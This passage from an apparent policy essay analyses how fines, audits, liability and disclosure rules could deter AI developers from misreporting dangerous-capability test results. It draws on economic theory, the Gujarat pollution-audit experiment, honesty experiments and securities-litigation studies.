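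Several recent papers on AI derive similar conditions for other kinds of reports. In *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026), an AI agent proposes an action and explains why it complies with the rules. There is one check instead of two stages, and the agent has no incentive to give a false explanation when the chance of detection, multiplied by the sum of the gain and the penalty, exceeds the gain (ignoring the resources needed to produce each explanation). Checks need not be frequent or perfect, especially if the reviewer rejects whatever it cannot verify. *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) considers a business that tells its insurer which type of AI model it runs. The smallest penalty that works is the gain from misreporting divided by the chance of detection, so no finite penalty deters a profitable lie that nobody can detect. Raising the fine therefore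 won't help much if Larkfield can delete its logs without anyone noticing.

The model overstates how well the law deters false statements by treating exposure after release as independent of review. The lies that pass review are probably better hidden, so outsiders are also less likely to find them. In another respect, it understates deterrence, because it covers only a single release. A developer that expects to return to the same reviewer every few months has more to lose from being caught, which raises C.

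### The price of honesty

Authorities can also reduce what developers lose by being honest. If developers that report bad news got a quicker procedure, and this halved G to 50, the fine needed in the main example would fall from 450 to 200.

Liability can also encourage false statements. Suppose the report of the 58 gives future plaintiffs evidence that Larkfield knew of a danger, and the company puts the expected cost of their lawsuits at 50. Honest reporting now costs 150 instead of 100, and the fine needed to deter a false report rises to 700. Each extra million in expected liability from an honest report raises the required fine by five million.

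This puts the lawyers' worry in numbers, and there is some reason to take it seriously. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for AI insurance, points to cyber insurance, where companies have buried the findings of investigations to avoid creating evidence of negligence, and says there is no reason to expect AI companies to behave differently. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) suggested safe harbors to encourage companies to share what they know about risks early enough for others to act.

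In both works, the harm comes from liability for what an honest document reveals. Neither shows that penalties for lying reduce candor, and a legislator can treat that liability separately from those penalties. A safe harbor that stops plaintiffs from using an accurate report reduces the legal risk of being honest. If it also protects inaccurate reports, it reduces the risk of lying too, and the incentive to be honest could be no stronger than before.

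Developers that believe their models are safe can also have reason to fear large fines. If courts wrongly imposed the 450 fine on 5% of honest but mistaken reassurances, each mistaken reassurance would carry an expected penalty of 22.5. The average across all honest reassurances would be lower, since many are correct, but a cautious company might still prefer to say less. The good-faith exception reduces this risk, but it also reduces p for liars, because some of them will appear to have made an honest mistake.

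### Silence, vagueness and exaggeration

Vague statements and omissions can also mislead a reviewer, and economists have studied them since the early 1980s. Their best-known result is the surprisingly optimistic one that a seller who can withhold information but can't lie will disclose the truth. In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) gives the example of a seller whose box can hold up to 100 apples. If he says that it holds "at least six", buyers conclude that it holds exactly six, since with seven he would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If he says nothing, they assume the box is empty. He therefore does best by stating the true number, even though nobody requires him to and he has no competitors. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, similarly concluded that buyers expect any information a salesman withholds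 to be unfavorable.

This result holds only if buyers know that the seller has counted the apples. If readers always knew which tests an AI developer had run, disclosure laws would be almost unnecessary, because readers would treat every missing result as a bad one and developers would publish everything to avoid that. Larkfield's customers don't know that a run with web search took place, so they have no reason to infer anything from the missing result.

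The theorem also requires a check after the sale. Grossman assumes that anyone can then verify the seller's statement for free, and says that something must happen at that point to reward sellers according to their true quality. For example, his diamond seller guarantees the stone's weight and takes it back if it proves lighter. Because the theorem assumes that false statements have consequences, it does not support the idea that a market can do without such consequences.

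Grossman argues that when quality is hard to verify, a full warranty can substitute for a guarantee of quality. A buyer can't easily check how well a factory built a car but can easily tell when it breaks down, so the seller can offer a warranty against breakdowns. If the seller offers anything less than a full warranty, buyers in Grossman's model conclude that he is trying to mislead them. An AI developer could similarly promise to pay for any catastrophe its model helps to cause, but the damage might exceed the company's assets, in which case the warranty would not be full.

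At the opposite extreme, nobody can verify anything and lying carries no penalty. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that some information can still get through, but only in coarse categories. In its standard example, every value is equally likely and each side's loss grows with the square of its distance from the outcome it wants. Suppose regulators want safeguards that match a model's score on a 100-point danger scale, while Larkfield always wants safeguards suited to a score 10 points lower. Larkfield can then credibly report at most two categories, "below 70" and "above 70". Regulators respond as if the score were at the middle of the reported range, which is 35 or 85. If the score is exactly 70, Larkfield wants safeguards for 60, which is equally far from both, so it has no reason to prefer either report. With more categories, Larkfield would sometimes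 gain by reporting one that is too low. If the two sides' preferred safeguards differ by 25 points or more, the report conveys nothing.

Developers therefore describe a score of 31 and a score of 62 in the same words. This theory would predict vague frameworks and phrases such as "no meaningful help", even from developers that never state a false number. More detailed forms alone wouldn't solve the problem, because without any check readers would have no reason to believe the extra detail.

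Real safety statements fall between these extremes, since developers can lie but may face consequences. In *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, Kartik (2008) gave the sender of a message a cost that rises ever more steeply with the size of the lie. He names random audits followed by penalties as one source of such a cost. Nearly every sender in his model exaggerates, and the receiver, who expects this, discounts what she hears. She would discount an honest sender's claim too, and so think him worse than he is. Senders of the highest quality, and some a little below it, all make the same top claims, so the receiver cannot tell them apart.

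Kartik found that messages come close to the truth when lying is very costly, and are greatly inflated and much less informative when it costs almost nothing. A penalty too small to stop exaggeration can therefore still make reports more informative. In the main example, a fine of 449 achieved nothing and one of 451 stopped the lie, but that all-or-nothing result arose because the example gave Larkfield only one possible lie.

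A second example shows why small exaggerations are hard to eliminate. Suppose each point that Larkfield takes off its score earns it $2 million, and the expected penalty is $100,000 times the square of the number of points. Taking off one point earns $2 million and costs $100,000. The most profitable lie is to take off ten points, which earns $20 million and costs $10 million. Doubling the penalty reduces the most profitable lie to five points, but no finite increase reduces it to zero.

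*Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) proves a similar result for companies that deploy AI. A company declares the mix of situations in which it will use a system, and an auditor tests the system on that mix. Officials later compare the declaration with usage logs and charge a penalty based on the difference. The company always gains from some small misstatement, but the penalty limits how many extra failures it can hide. In general, quadrupling the penalty halves that limit, so officials can set the penalty according to how much inaccuracy they will tolerate. The American statutes are less strict about small lies than either model, since they exempt immaterial misstatements.

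### Audits and liability alongside advance rules

Regulators of monopolies, such as electricity companies, have long had to rely on the costs that firms report. In 1984, Baron and Besanko modelled a regulator that sets a firm's price from its reported costs and can audit those costs afterwards. Firms gain by overstating costs, so the best policy is to audit high reports and impose the largest available penalty when true costs turn out to be low. The equivalent for AI would be to audit the most reassuring model cards, rather than those in which the developer already admits a problem.

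However, if the threat of audits makes every firm honest, a regulator has no reason to spend money on checking, and once firms realize this they can lie again. *Optimal Regulation and Information Institutions with Hidden Network Equilibria* (2026), a general model of regulation, therefore requires the government to commit in advance to checking a fixed share of reports, whatever they contain. If an audit always uncovers a lie and removes the gain from it, the share needed to deter lying depends only on the gain and the fine. With a gain of $100 million and a fine of $1 million, the government would have to audit about 99% of reports. With a fine of $450 million, it would have to audit about 18%. Illinois's yearly audits are roughly this kind of commitment, because the law fixes their timing and officials can't skip them to save money.

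Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, explained why combining advance rules with later liability is usually better than relying on either alone, though legislators often treat them as alternatives. Companies in his model know how much harm they could do, but the regulator knows only the average and must set the same standard for all. Regulation alone therefore demands too little from the most dangerous companies. Liability would correct this if companies always paid for the harm they caused, but some are never sued and others can't afford the damages. For example, a company with $200 million in assets and a 50% chance of being sued will treat a possible $1 billion disaster as if it would cost $100 million.

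When authorities use both a standard and liability, the standard sets a minimum and liability gives the more dangerous companies a reason to exceed it. The standard can then be lower than it would be on its own. In 1990, Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson gave another argument for combining the two. Companies that are unsure how a court will judge their precautions may take too few, and a minimum standard set in advance can make up some of the shortfall.

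Under Shavell's theorem, if the chance of a suit or the amount a company can pay is low enough, liability changes nobody's behavior and regulation alone does just as well. Capping a penalty at $1 million has much the same effect as leaving every company with $1 million in assets. Where that penalty is the only later sanction, the outcome depends almost entirely on the standard set in advance, and in California the developer writes much of that standard itself. Ordinary lawsuits over actual harm have no such cap, but they don't cover a false statement that has hurt nobody.

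Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, lists four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run. For frontier AI, developers know far more about the risk than officials do, which favors liability. The possible size of a catastrophe and the difficulty of tracing a harm to one model both favor regulation.

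A weak advance rule can even reduce safety. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) analyzes a case in which one company builds a general-purpose model and another adapts it for a particular use. If the regulator sets a low safety standard for the second company only, the first may do less safety work and leave the rest to its customer, and the final product can end up less safe than with no rule. The paper covers safety work rather than statements about it, but rules on statements could create a similar problem if they made downstream companies vouch for a model that only its developer can examine properly.

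### Deliberate ignorance

So far Larkfield has known about the 58. A law that punishes only statements the speaker knows to be false also gives Larkfield a reason not to find out, and this may be the most serious theoretical objection to penalties for false statements.

Suppose that before testing, Larkfield sees a 30% chance of a bad result, meaning a score above 50. Testing is worth $20 million to the company whatever the result, because it helps engineers improve the product. With a $1 million fine, Larkfield will test and will lie about a bad result. Reporting that result honestly would cost it $100 million, and lying recovers $44.9 million on average, so a bad result costs it $55.1 million. At a 30% chance, the expected cost is $16.5 million, which is less than the $20 million benefit, so Larkfield runs the test. If the fine rises to just above $450 million, Larkfield would report a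 bad result honestly and lose the full $100 million. The expected cost of testing is then $30 million, which exceeds the benefit, so Larkfield skips the test and can truthfully write that it has no evidence of danger.

The public may be worse off after the fine increases, because nobody then knows about the danger. Before the increase, a dishonest Larkfield knew about it and might have quietly fixed some of it, and its reviewer had an even chance of discovering the lie.

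Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, analyzed this effect for ordinary products. When disclosure is voluntary, a company with bad test results can stay silent and hope that buyers assume it never tested. This makes testing fairly attractive, because the company can publish good results and hide bad ones. When companies must disclose whatever they know, silence implies that they know nothing, and buyers treat the product as an average risk. Testing is then less attractive, so companies do less of it. Either system can be better for society, depending on whether the extra good results that companies find and publish under voluntary disclosure outweigh the bad results they hide.

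The contrast is even sharper when testing is free, as in *The Economics of Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1984). If sellers have no duty to disclose test results, buyers assume that a silent seller has tested the product and disliked the result, so sellers test and publish. If disclosure is required, buyers can take silence to mean that the seller hasn't tested, so sellers may stop testing.

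But less testing is not always a loss. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, found that sellers who may withhold information spend too much on acquiring it, and that requiring them to disclose it is socially desirable. Some information only helps a seller get a better price, while other information lets people use the product better or makes it more valuable. A test for dangerous capabilities mostly provides the second kind, since its result should change who gets access and what safeguards the developer adds. Society therefore loses more if AI developers stop running such tests than if, say, antique dealers stop having their stock valued.

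The usual reply is to require the test. Polinsky and Shavell accept that if the government could perfectly control how much companies learn about their products, it should make them disclose all of it. Larkfield saves $10 million by skipping the test. If an auditor would notice the missing test four times out of five, a fine of $12.5 million would remove the advantage. That is far less than the $450 million for a false result, because a missing test is much easier to spot, but it is still well above California's cap.

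Some laws already reduce the benefit of ignorance without prescribing a test. Under California's good-faith exception, a developer that called its model safe without testing it would struggle to show that the statement was reasonable. Liability for harm can have a similar effect. In *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, Shavell (1992) examined when liability gives people good reason to learn about the dangers they create. They have good reason when they must pay for harm regardless of fault. Under a fault-based rule, their incentive depends largely on whether the court judges them by what they knew or by what they should have found out.

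A duty to test is only as good as its description of the test. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of American bicycle makers, who had to test their brakes with a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and didn't have to test how long the brake cables lasted. Larkfield could satisfy a duty to run its 100 questions by running them without web search. In *Disclosure of Product Quality Under Imperfect Information*, a working paper for the Federal Trade Commission, Golding (1982) warned that compulsory tests can reduce welfare as well as raise it. A pointless test costs money and may reassure people who should be worried.

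Sellers who choose their own tests can also reveal little. DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019), in *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, found that simple pass/fail tests are then likely to dominate the market. Buyers can't learn from a pass how close the product came to failing. Many AI safety frameworks similarly set a threshold that the model is either above or below. DeMarzo and colleagues conclude that a social planner could improve matters by raising the standard for a pass. Current American laws leave that standard to the developer.

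The law could also treat deliberate ignorance as a form of knowledge. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025), which tries to define what a company knows when it relies on AI systems, describes a company as wilfully blind if it avoids a method likely to reveal the truth, and as reckless or negligent if it relies on a method it has reason to distrust or has not properly checked. It argues that using an AI system for high-stakes decisions without any validation would be evidence of a gross departure from accepted practice. Under a rule that treated wilful blindness as knowledge, Larkfield would be liable if its staff had avoided the run with web search because they expected a score above 50. An investigator would need internal messages to prove that motive. If the law instead required the run with web search, the motive would not matter, but officials would have to revise the law whenever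 developers gave their models new tools.

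## Experiments on truthful reporting

Larkfield's calculation used invented figures because nobody knows how often AI developers lie or how often outsiders would find out. Researchers can avoid this problem by studying a setting where they can measure the truth themselves and change what happens to people who misreport it. The most informative experiment of this kind dealt with factory pollution in western India.

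### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat ordered heavily polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. A certified auditor visits each factory three times a year, measures pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the state regulator. The factory chooses the auditor and pays the fee.

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) studied a system in which auditors had little reason to fear the penalties for false reports. The regulator could withdraw a cheating auditor's certification and void the reports they had written for other clients, but it considered audit reports useless for enforcement and gave them little more than a formal review. When asked, regulators, auditors and factories all agreed that the system produced unreliable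 information. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit on average, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

The researchers and the regulator then changed the rules for a randomly chosen half of 473 small and medium-sized factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. For two years, these factories had to accept an auditor the researchers picked at random. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers'. The least accurate quarter received 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half received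 52,500, a difference of about $350.

In the terms of the Larkfield model, the new rules removed most of what an auditor gained by lying and made exposure more likely, but left the legal fine for a false report unchanged.

Late in the second year, the engineers also took repeat measurements at factories under the old rules, without warning the auditors. Auditors had reported 7% of these factories as above the legal limit for dust from boiler chimneys, but the engineers found 59% above it. Auditors had placed 73% of the factories between three quarters of the limit and the limit, where the engineers found only 19%. A reading just below the limit clears the factory without attracting attention. Across all pollutants, auditors had reported nearly 85% of readings as within the limit, while the engineers found about 56%.

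The new rules cut this excess of 29 percentage points by about 80%, but auditors still reported suspiciously many dust readings just below the limit (39%, against 14% in the repeat measurements). Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time. Their readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at factories under the new rules, so the improvement did not come only from honest firms replacing dishonest ones.

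Pollution also fell. About six months after the last audits, average readings at factories under the new rules were 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others (a standard deviation measures how widely readings normally vary). Most of the improvement was in water pollution. The size of the effect depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories under the old rules, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

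The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the factories that cut their pollution were the dirtiest ones. They also faced the greatest risk of punishment from an accurate report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the factory's utilities for more than 70% of readings above ten times the limit, but for fewer than 10% of readings below 1.5 times the limit. Accurate reports therefore seem to have changed factories' behavior mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them.

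The experiment also provides some evidence on whether people respond to stricter checking by saying less. Factories could have stopped filing audits once they expected honest ones. In the first year, 70% filed under the new rules and 74% under the old. In the second year, the figures were 70% and 64%. Neither difference was statistically significant. This is mildly reassuring, but factories that didn't file risked closure, and auditors had to fill in a standard form, so they couldn't replace a bad number with a vague paragraph as the writer of a model card can.

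### What the experiment can't separate

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, and the sample was too small to test each one separately, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. We don't know whether repeat measurements alone, or paying auditors from a central fund alone, would have cut false readings by 80%.

The researchers also doubted that some parts would work alone. An auditor who is paid a higher fee can keep inventing readings if nobody checks them. Even when somebody checks a fifth of the readings, auditors still benefit from a reputation for leniency if factories choose them. A legislator who copied only one part might get much less than the full effect, or no effect.

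Two findings hint at the effects of separate parts of the new rules, but both are weaker evidence than the main result. Reported pollution at factories under the new rules rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that the pay mattered, though something else could have changed at the start of that year. Auditors also became more accurate at factories under the old rules after engineers had recently rechecked one of their clients, perhaps because they realized that those factories could be rechecked too.

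More checking doesn't always have such a large effect. In a companion experiment with the same regulator, described in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) doubled the inspection rate for some factories and assigned the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly. The regulator normally sent inspectors where it expected the worst pollution, and Duflo and colleagues estimated that these targeted visits led to three times as much cleanup as the same number of random ones. Random checks can work well against false reports, because repeating any reading can expose a false one, but they can still be an inefficient way to find the most dangerous factories. An AI regulator would likewise need both to catch false reports and to find the most serious dangers.

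Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated that the audit reform cost $1,300 per factory and brought benefits of $7,300, mainly from lower pollution. Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors across the state in 2015, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. The experiment covered only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warned that the effect might fade if, for example, the people repeating the measurements began to collude with the auditors.

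India's national audit rules, in force since August 2025, provide for auditors to be assigned at random and penalized if they falsify data, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* argued that India still needed a central or pooled fund so that companies would not pay their auditors directly.

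### Lying when nobody can check

In the Larkfield model, a developer lies whenever it would gain from lying. Most people in laboratory experiments don't behave like this, even when they are certain to get away with it.

In the standard experiment, participants roll a die in private, report the number and receive more money for a higher one. The experimenter can't tell whether any one person lied, but can compare the group's average report with the average expected if everyone were honest. *Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2016) combined 90 such studies, with more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries. On average, people gave up about three quarters of what they could have gained by lying. In a typical experiment with a maximum payment of $1, they earned about 62 cents, compared with about 50 for honest reports. The pattern held even when the stakes were 500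 times higher.

Abeler and colleagues then ran new experiments with more than 1,600 participants to find out why. In one, a computer made the random draw, so the researchers could later see who had lied. Participants exaggerated significantly less, even though the procedure was designed to reassure them that lying would have no material consequences. In another, the researchers raised the chance of drawing a high result from 10% to 60%. The share of people who falsely reported one rose by almost 30 percentage points, apparently because the lie was more believable. Taken together, the results best fitted the explanation that people want both to be honest and to be seen as honest.

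If the same is true of the people who write model cards, keeping a record of test results that an outsider may later read could make them more candid, even without a fine. False statements may also be more likely where they would look ordinary. If most models really do score low on a virus test, for example, a false low score will not stand out, so its author risks little embarrassment.

Abeler and colleagues also changed what participants believed about how others would report, but this did not affect what the participants themselves reported. That is some evidence against the idea that developers distort their results simply because they think their rivals do. However, the participants did not face losing customers to less honest competitors, as developers might.

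Results vary a good deal around these averages, and researchers still disagree about what makes people lie. *The truth about lies* (2019), a review of 565 experiments, described the findings on when people are dishonest as partly contradictory.

### Silence and disclosed conflicts of interest

Grossman's theorem predicts that buyers will assume the worst when a seller stays silent, and that sellers will therefore disclose everything. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in a simple game. A sender knew a piece of information and could reveal it or stay silent, but could not lie. A receiver then guessed the information. Receivers knew that the sender had it, as the theorem requires.

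Senders revealed good news and withheld bad news. Withholding bad news worked because many receivers were not suspicious enough when senders stayed silent. On average, senders' beliefs about how receivers would react were accurate.

Receivers made this mistake when they did not get repeated feedback about what senders had withheld. Readers of model cards get little such feedback, because a company releases only a few major models a year and outsiders rarely learn what a card left out. Published look-back checks could therefore make omissions less profitable, even without fines, because customers would learn which ones to distrust.

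Developers could also warn readers about their own bias, for example by stating in the card that they designed the tests themselves or paid the outside evaluator. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, found that such warnings can make matters worse. In their experiment, people estimated the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had seen it more closely, and some advisers earned more if the estimate was too high. Having to disclose this interest could lead these advisers to exaggerate more, partly because they expected listeners to discount their advice and partly because they felt the warning entitled them to exaggerate. Listeners did not discount the advice enough to offset the exaggeration.

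Later experiments had mixed results. In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) acknowledged that feedback, sanctions and social norms reduced the harm in some of them. They gave these results limited weight because disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose. It would be harder to discount a statement from an engineer who sincerely believes that the company's model is safe. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy ran another coin-jar experiment in which advisers had reputations to protect. They concluded that compulsory disclosure can worsen the problem and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

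The Gujarat results support the same conclusion. Everyone there already knew that factories paid their auditors, yet the audit reports were still unreliable. The reports improved when the researchers removed the conflict of interest and had engineers repeat the measurements.

### The signature that made no difference

*Signing at the Beginning Makes Ethics Salient and Decreases Dishonest Self-reports*, a 2012 paper, once seemed to provide strong evidence for a much simpler remedy. It reported that people filled in forms more honestly if they signed a declaration of honesty at the top, before they had a chance to cheat, instead of at the bottom.

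The paper described two laboratory experiments, with 101 and 60 participants, and a field experiment on about 13,500 customers of a car insurer. Customers had to report their odometer mileage, and those who signed at the top of the form reported driving about 2,400 miles more than those who signed at the bottom. Since people who drive more generally pay more for insurance, the researchers took the higher figure as a sign of honesty. Governments around the world spent time and money putting the idea into practice.

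Three researchers, including one author of the 2012 paper, tried to build on its finding but repeatedly found no effect. The other four original authors then joined them to repeat the first laboratory experiment with 1,235 people. *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020) reports this replication and five related studies, with 5,794 participants in total. The position of the signature made no detectable difference in any of the six studies.

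They also reexamined the insurance data. Before the experiment began, customers in one group had already driven about 15,000 miles more on average than customers in the other, a difference that should almost never occur when thousands of people are assigned at random. They posted the data online, and outside researchers found strong evidence that someone had fabricated it. The journal retracted the 2012 paper in September 2021, according to a note by one of its authors, Mazar (2023). The paper had passed review before publication, and the problem was discovered only when other people could see the raw data. A model card could easily pass review with a similar problem if nobody outside the company ever sees the test logs.

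The failed replication compared signing at the top with signing at the bottom, and Kristal and colleagues stressed that it did not settle whether signing helps at all. Several laboratory studies have found that people cheat less after making an honesty pledge than after making none. But these studies mostly used short tasks with small sums at stake, and signing one more declaration may have little effect on the honesty of a company lawyer who signs them every week.

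A signature can also have legal force. Under an early version of California's SB 1047, an executive who deliberately lied in a certificate signed under penalty of perjury could have been prosecuted. The signature studies didn't test this kind of threat, which doesn't depend on reminding signers of their morals. But the studies do give lawmakers good reason to expect little from certification by executives if signing a false statement has no consequences for them.

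### From small auditors to large companies

The Gujarat auditors were small firms, and the best-paid earned about $350 more per audit than the worst-paid. A fine large enough to deter Larkfield would be about a million times that. Large companies might respond more strongly than the auditors did, because they employ people to calculate what a fine would cost them, but they also employ people to find other ways of avoiding the fine. While an auditor could either report the true reading or invent one, a large developer can also redesign the test, narrow the claim or have a lawyer remove it.

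Responsibility is also more spread out in a company than in a laboratory. The participant who rolls a die knows whether the reported number is a lie. At Larkfield, one engineer might run the test with web search, another might decide that it was only exploratory, and a writer who had never heard of it might state that every test stayed below 50. If people avoid lying partly because they don't want to be liars, that restraint will be weaker when nobody has to knowingly lie.

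Gujarat's auditors were also reporting on other companies. Once the central fund paid them, they lost no money by reporting a bad reading, though the factory did. A developer that writes its own model card is always hurt by the bad news it reports, so the experiment is better evidence about independent AI evaluators than about developers. The comparison with evaluators is still imperfect, because two engineers who measure dust in the same chimney with the same equipment can expect similar results, whereas two competent teams may get very different scores from the same AI model. A developer with good lawyers would contest the second team's score, possibly with good reason.

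These experiments show that people report more truthfully when they gain less by lying and somebody may check what they say. None of the experiments gave participants a lawyer or exposed them to lawsuits over an honest admission, and they don't show whether a company would respond to greater liability by admitting more or by publishing less.

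## What happened to company disclosures when liability rules changed

American courts and legislatures have several times made it easier or harder for investors to sue companies, and researchers have studied how disclosure changed as a result. These studies are the closest available evidence on whether later sanctions make AI developers more candid, and their findings at first appear to conflict.

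### Review first, liability afterwards

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must file a registration statement with the SEC, the federal securities regulator. Most of the statement is the prospectus, which tells investors about the business and its risks. SEC staff often reply with written comments, such as a request to support a claim, and the company files amended drafts until the staff have no more questions. The SEC later publishes the correspondence. Its staff check whether the disclosure looks adequate, but they don't vouch for its truth, and it is illegal for a company to tell investors that they do.

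Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 adds liability to this review. Investors who bought the shares can sue if the registration statement contains a material falsehood or a misleading omission of something material. They generally don't have to prove that the company knew of the error or was careless, so the company's liability is nearly strict. Directors and the banks that sell the shares are liable too, but they can avoid liability by proving that they investigated properly. They therefore have a strong reason, as the company does, to look for mistakes before the offering.

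If Larkfield sold shares and wrote in its prospectus that no test had scored above 50, it could be liable even if everyone involved had forgotten about the 58. Its conclusion that the model offers novices no meaningful help is closer to an opinion. The Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* (2015) that a sincere opinion isn't a false statement of fact merely because it proves wrong. An opinion can still mislead investors if the company omits facts that undermine it, and the 58 would probably be such a fact.

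Rule 10b-5, the SEC's main rule against fraud, applies more broadly, covering press releases, annual reports and interviews if they are connected with trading in securities. But investors, who usually sue in class actions, must show that the speaker knew the statement was false or was at least reckless. The Supreme Court confirmed in 2024 that they can't use the rule against pure silence, only against omissions that make something the company said misleading.

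Congress created a safe harbor for forecasts in the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995. Investors can't win a private suit over a forecast if the company labelled it as one and added "meaningful" warnings about what could go wrong. They also lose if they can't prove that the speaker knew the forecast was false. Some courts have read the first condition as protecting even a forecast the speaker didn't believe. The safe harbor doesn't cover statements of present fact or a company's first public offering, and it doesn't stop the SEC from bringing a case.

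Companies can choose whether to forecast their earnings, so researchers often count these forecasts to measure how much information managers volunteer. Everyone also learns within months whether a forecast was right, which is rarely true of a statement about AI risk.

### A ruling that made suing harder

In July 1999 the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states unexpectedly made securities class actions harder to bring. Investors there now had to plead facts strongly suggesting that a company had been "deliberately reckless", while ordinary recklessness was enough in the rest of the country. Houston, Lin and colleagues used the ruling as a natural experiment in *Litigation Risk and Voluntary Disclosure*. They matched 467 companies in the region with 467 similar ones elsewhere and compared the four years before the ruling with the four years after.

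The western companies disclosed less after the ruling, whereas they should have disclosed more if fear of lawsuits had been keeping managers quiet. Class actions fell by 50% more in the region than elsewhere, according to the American Accounting Association's *Company lawsuit risk may be disagreeable to its execs but benefits investors* (2019). The two groups had issued about the same number of forecasts before the ruling, but three years later the western companies averaged 2.5 a year and the others 3.5. The western companies also became about 6% less likely to issue any forecast in a given year. Houston and colleagues found the change mainly in forecasts of bad news.

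The way courts calculate damages helps to explain this. Investors who buy shares after managers learn of a problem but before they reveal it can claim that they paid too much. The sooner the company discloses the problem, the fewer such investors there are. Managers who expect lawsuits therefore have a reason to warn the market early, and that reason weakens when lawsuits become less likely.

The region includes Silicon Valley, where the dot-com crash began less than a year after the ruling, so technology companies may have stopped forecasting because they couldn't predict their earnings. Matching the companies reduces this problem but can't remove it. Later legal changes make the result more convincing. In 2007 the Supreme Court set a more uniform standard, which made suing easier again in the western states, and companies there became more likely to issue forecasts. Nevada changed its corporate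 law in 2001, which lowered the risk of litigation, and Nevada companies then forecast less.

A fourth change came in 2010, when the Supreme Court stopped investors from suing in American courts over shares bought on foreign exchanges. The American Accounting Association reports that companies with more of their shares on those exchanges cut back more on issuing forecasts. The dot-com crash is unlikely to explain all four results.

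In *Securities Class Actions and Conditional Conservatism*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2022) found that companies' accounting also became less conservative after the 1999 ruling. Conservative accounting recognizes likely losses sooner than likely gains, so this is another sign that managers became slower to admit bad news when investors found it harder to sue.

### State laws that seem to show the opposite

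In a derivative suit, shareholders sue a company's managers on the company's behalf, and any damages go to the company. Between 1989 and 2005, 23 states passed "universal demand" laws, which require shareholders to ask the board of directors to sue before they can file a derivative suit. Boards usually refuse, because most of their members would be defendants.

Bourveau, Lou and Wang (2018), in *Shareholder litigation and corporate disclosure*, compared companies incorporated in states that had passed such a law with companies in states that hadn't. Their main sample had 30,873 yearly observations from 1998 to 2007. After the laws passed, companies issued earnings forecasts about 12% more often on the main measure, which uses logarithms, or about 29% more often by raw count for an average company. The section of the annual report where managers discuss results grew by about 7%, and voluntary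 filings with the SEC rose by about 8%.

The extra forecasts contained bad news as well as good and were more precise. The increase came mainly from companies that had faced a high risk of derivative suits or worked in unpredictable industries, where an honest forecast is most likely to prove wrong. Lawyers who worry about a chilling effect would expect this. Bourveau and colleagues also found the increase among companies with widely dispersed institutional shareholders. They suggest that these shareholders demanded more information because they could no longer rely on lawsuits to control managers.

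The evidence is weaker than the size of the sample implies. Data on forecasts began only in 1998, so the forecast result rests on the last five states to pass a law. More fundamentally, the laws may not have reduced lawsuits at all. Bourveau and colleagues cite an estimate that derivative suits fell by a third. But Toynbee (2021), in *The Need to Validate Exogenous Shocks*, describes a study she and three co-authors did of derivative suits against American public companies from 1996 to 2015, which found no significant effect. Such suits were rare in these states both before and after the laws.

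Managers might still have felt safer, so Toynbee and her co-authors also looked for changes in disclosure. They found some, but small adjustments to the statistical model made the results appear or disappear, and several of the changes had started before the laws passed. Bourveau and colleagues had tested for disclosure changes before the laws passed and found none. More than twenty other papers had used the same laws to study the effects of litigation, so much of that literature may share the problem.

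### Why the two results might both be right

Even if the state laws did reduce lawsuits, the two results needn't contradict each other, because they concern different kinds of lawsuit. A class action under Rule 10b-5 is about what a company told investors. Derivative suits can be about almost any misconduct, and Toynbee reports that those brought without a parallel class action mostly concern matters such as excessive pay, bad mergers and deals between a company and its insiders. A law that protects managers from derivative suits can change how they run the company, and so change what they have to report.

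Boone, Fich and Griffin (2023), in *Shareholder litigation risk and the information environment*, examined both natural experiments and confirmed that companies disclosed less often after the court ruling and more often after the state laws. They also measured information asymmetry, meaning how much more some market participants know than others. It did not change significantly after the ruling, but it rose after the state laws, even though companies were disclosing more often. They attribute this increase mainly to changes in what the companies were doing.

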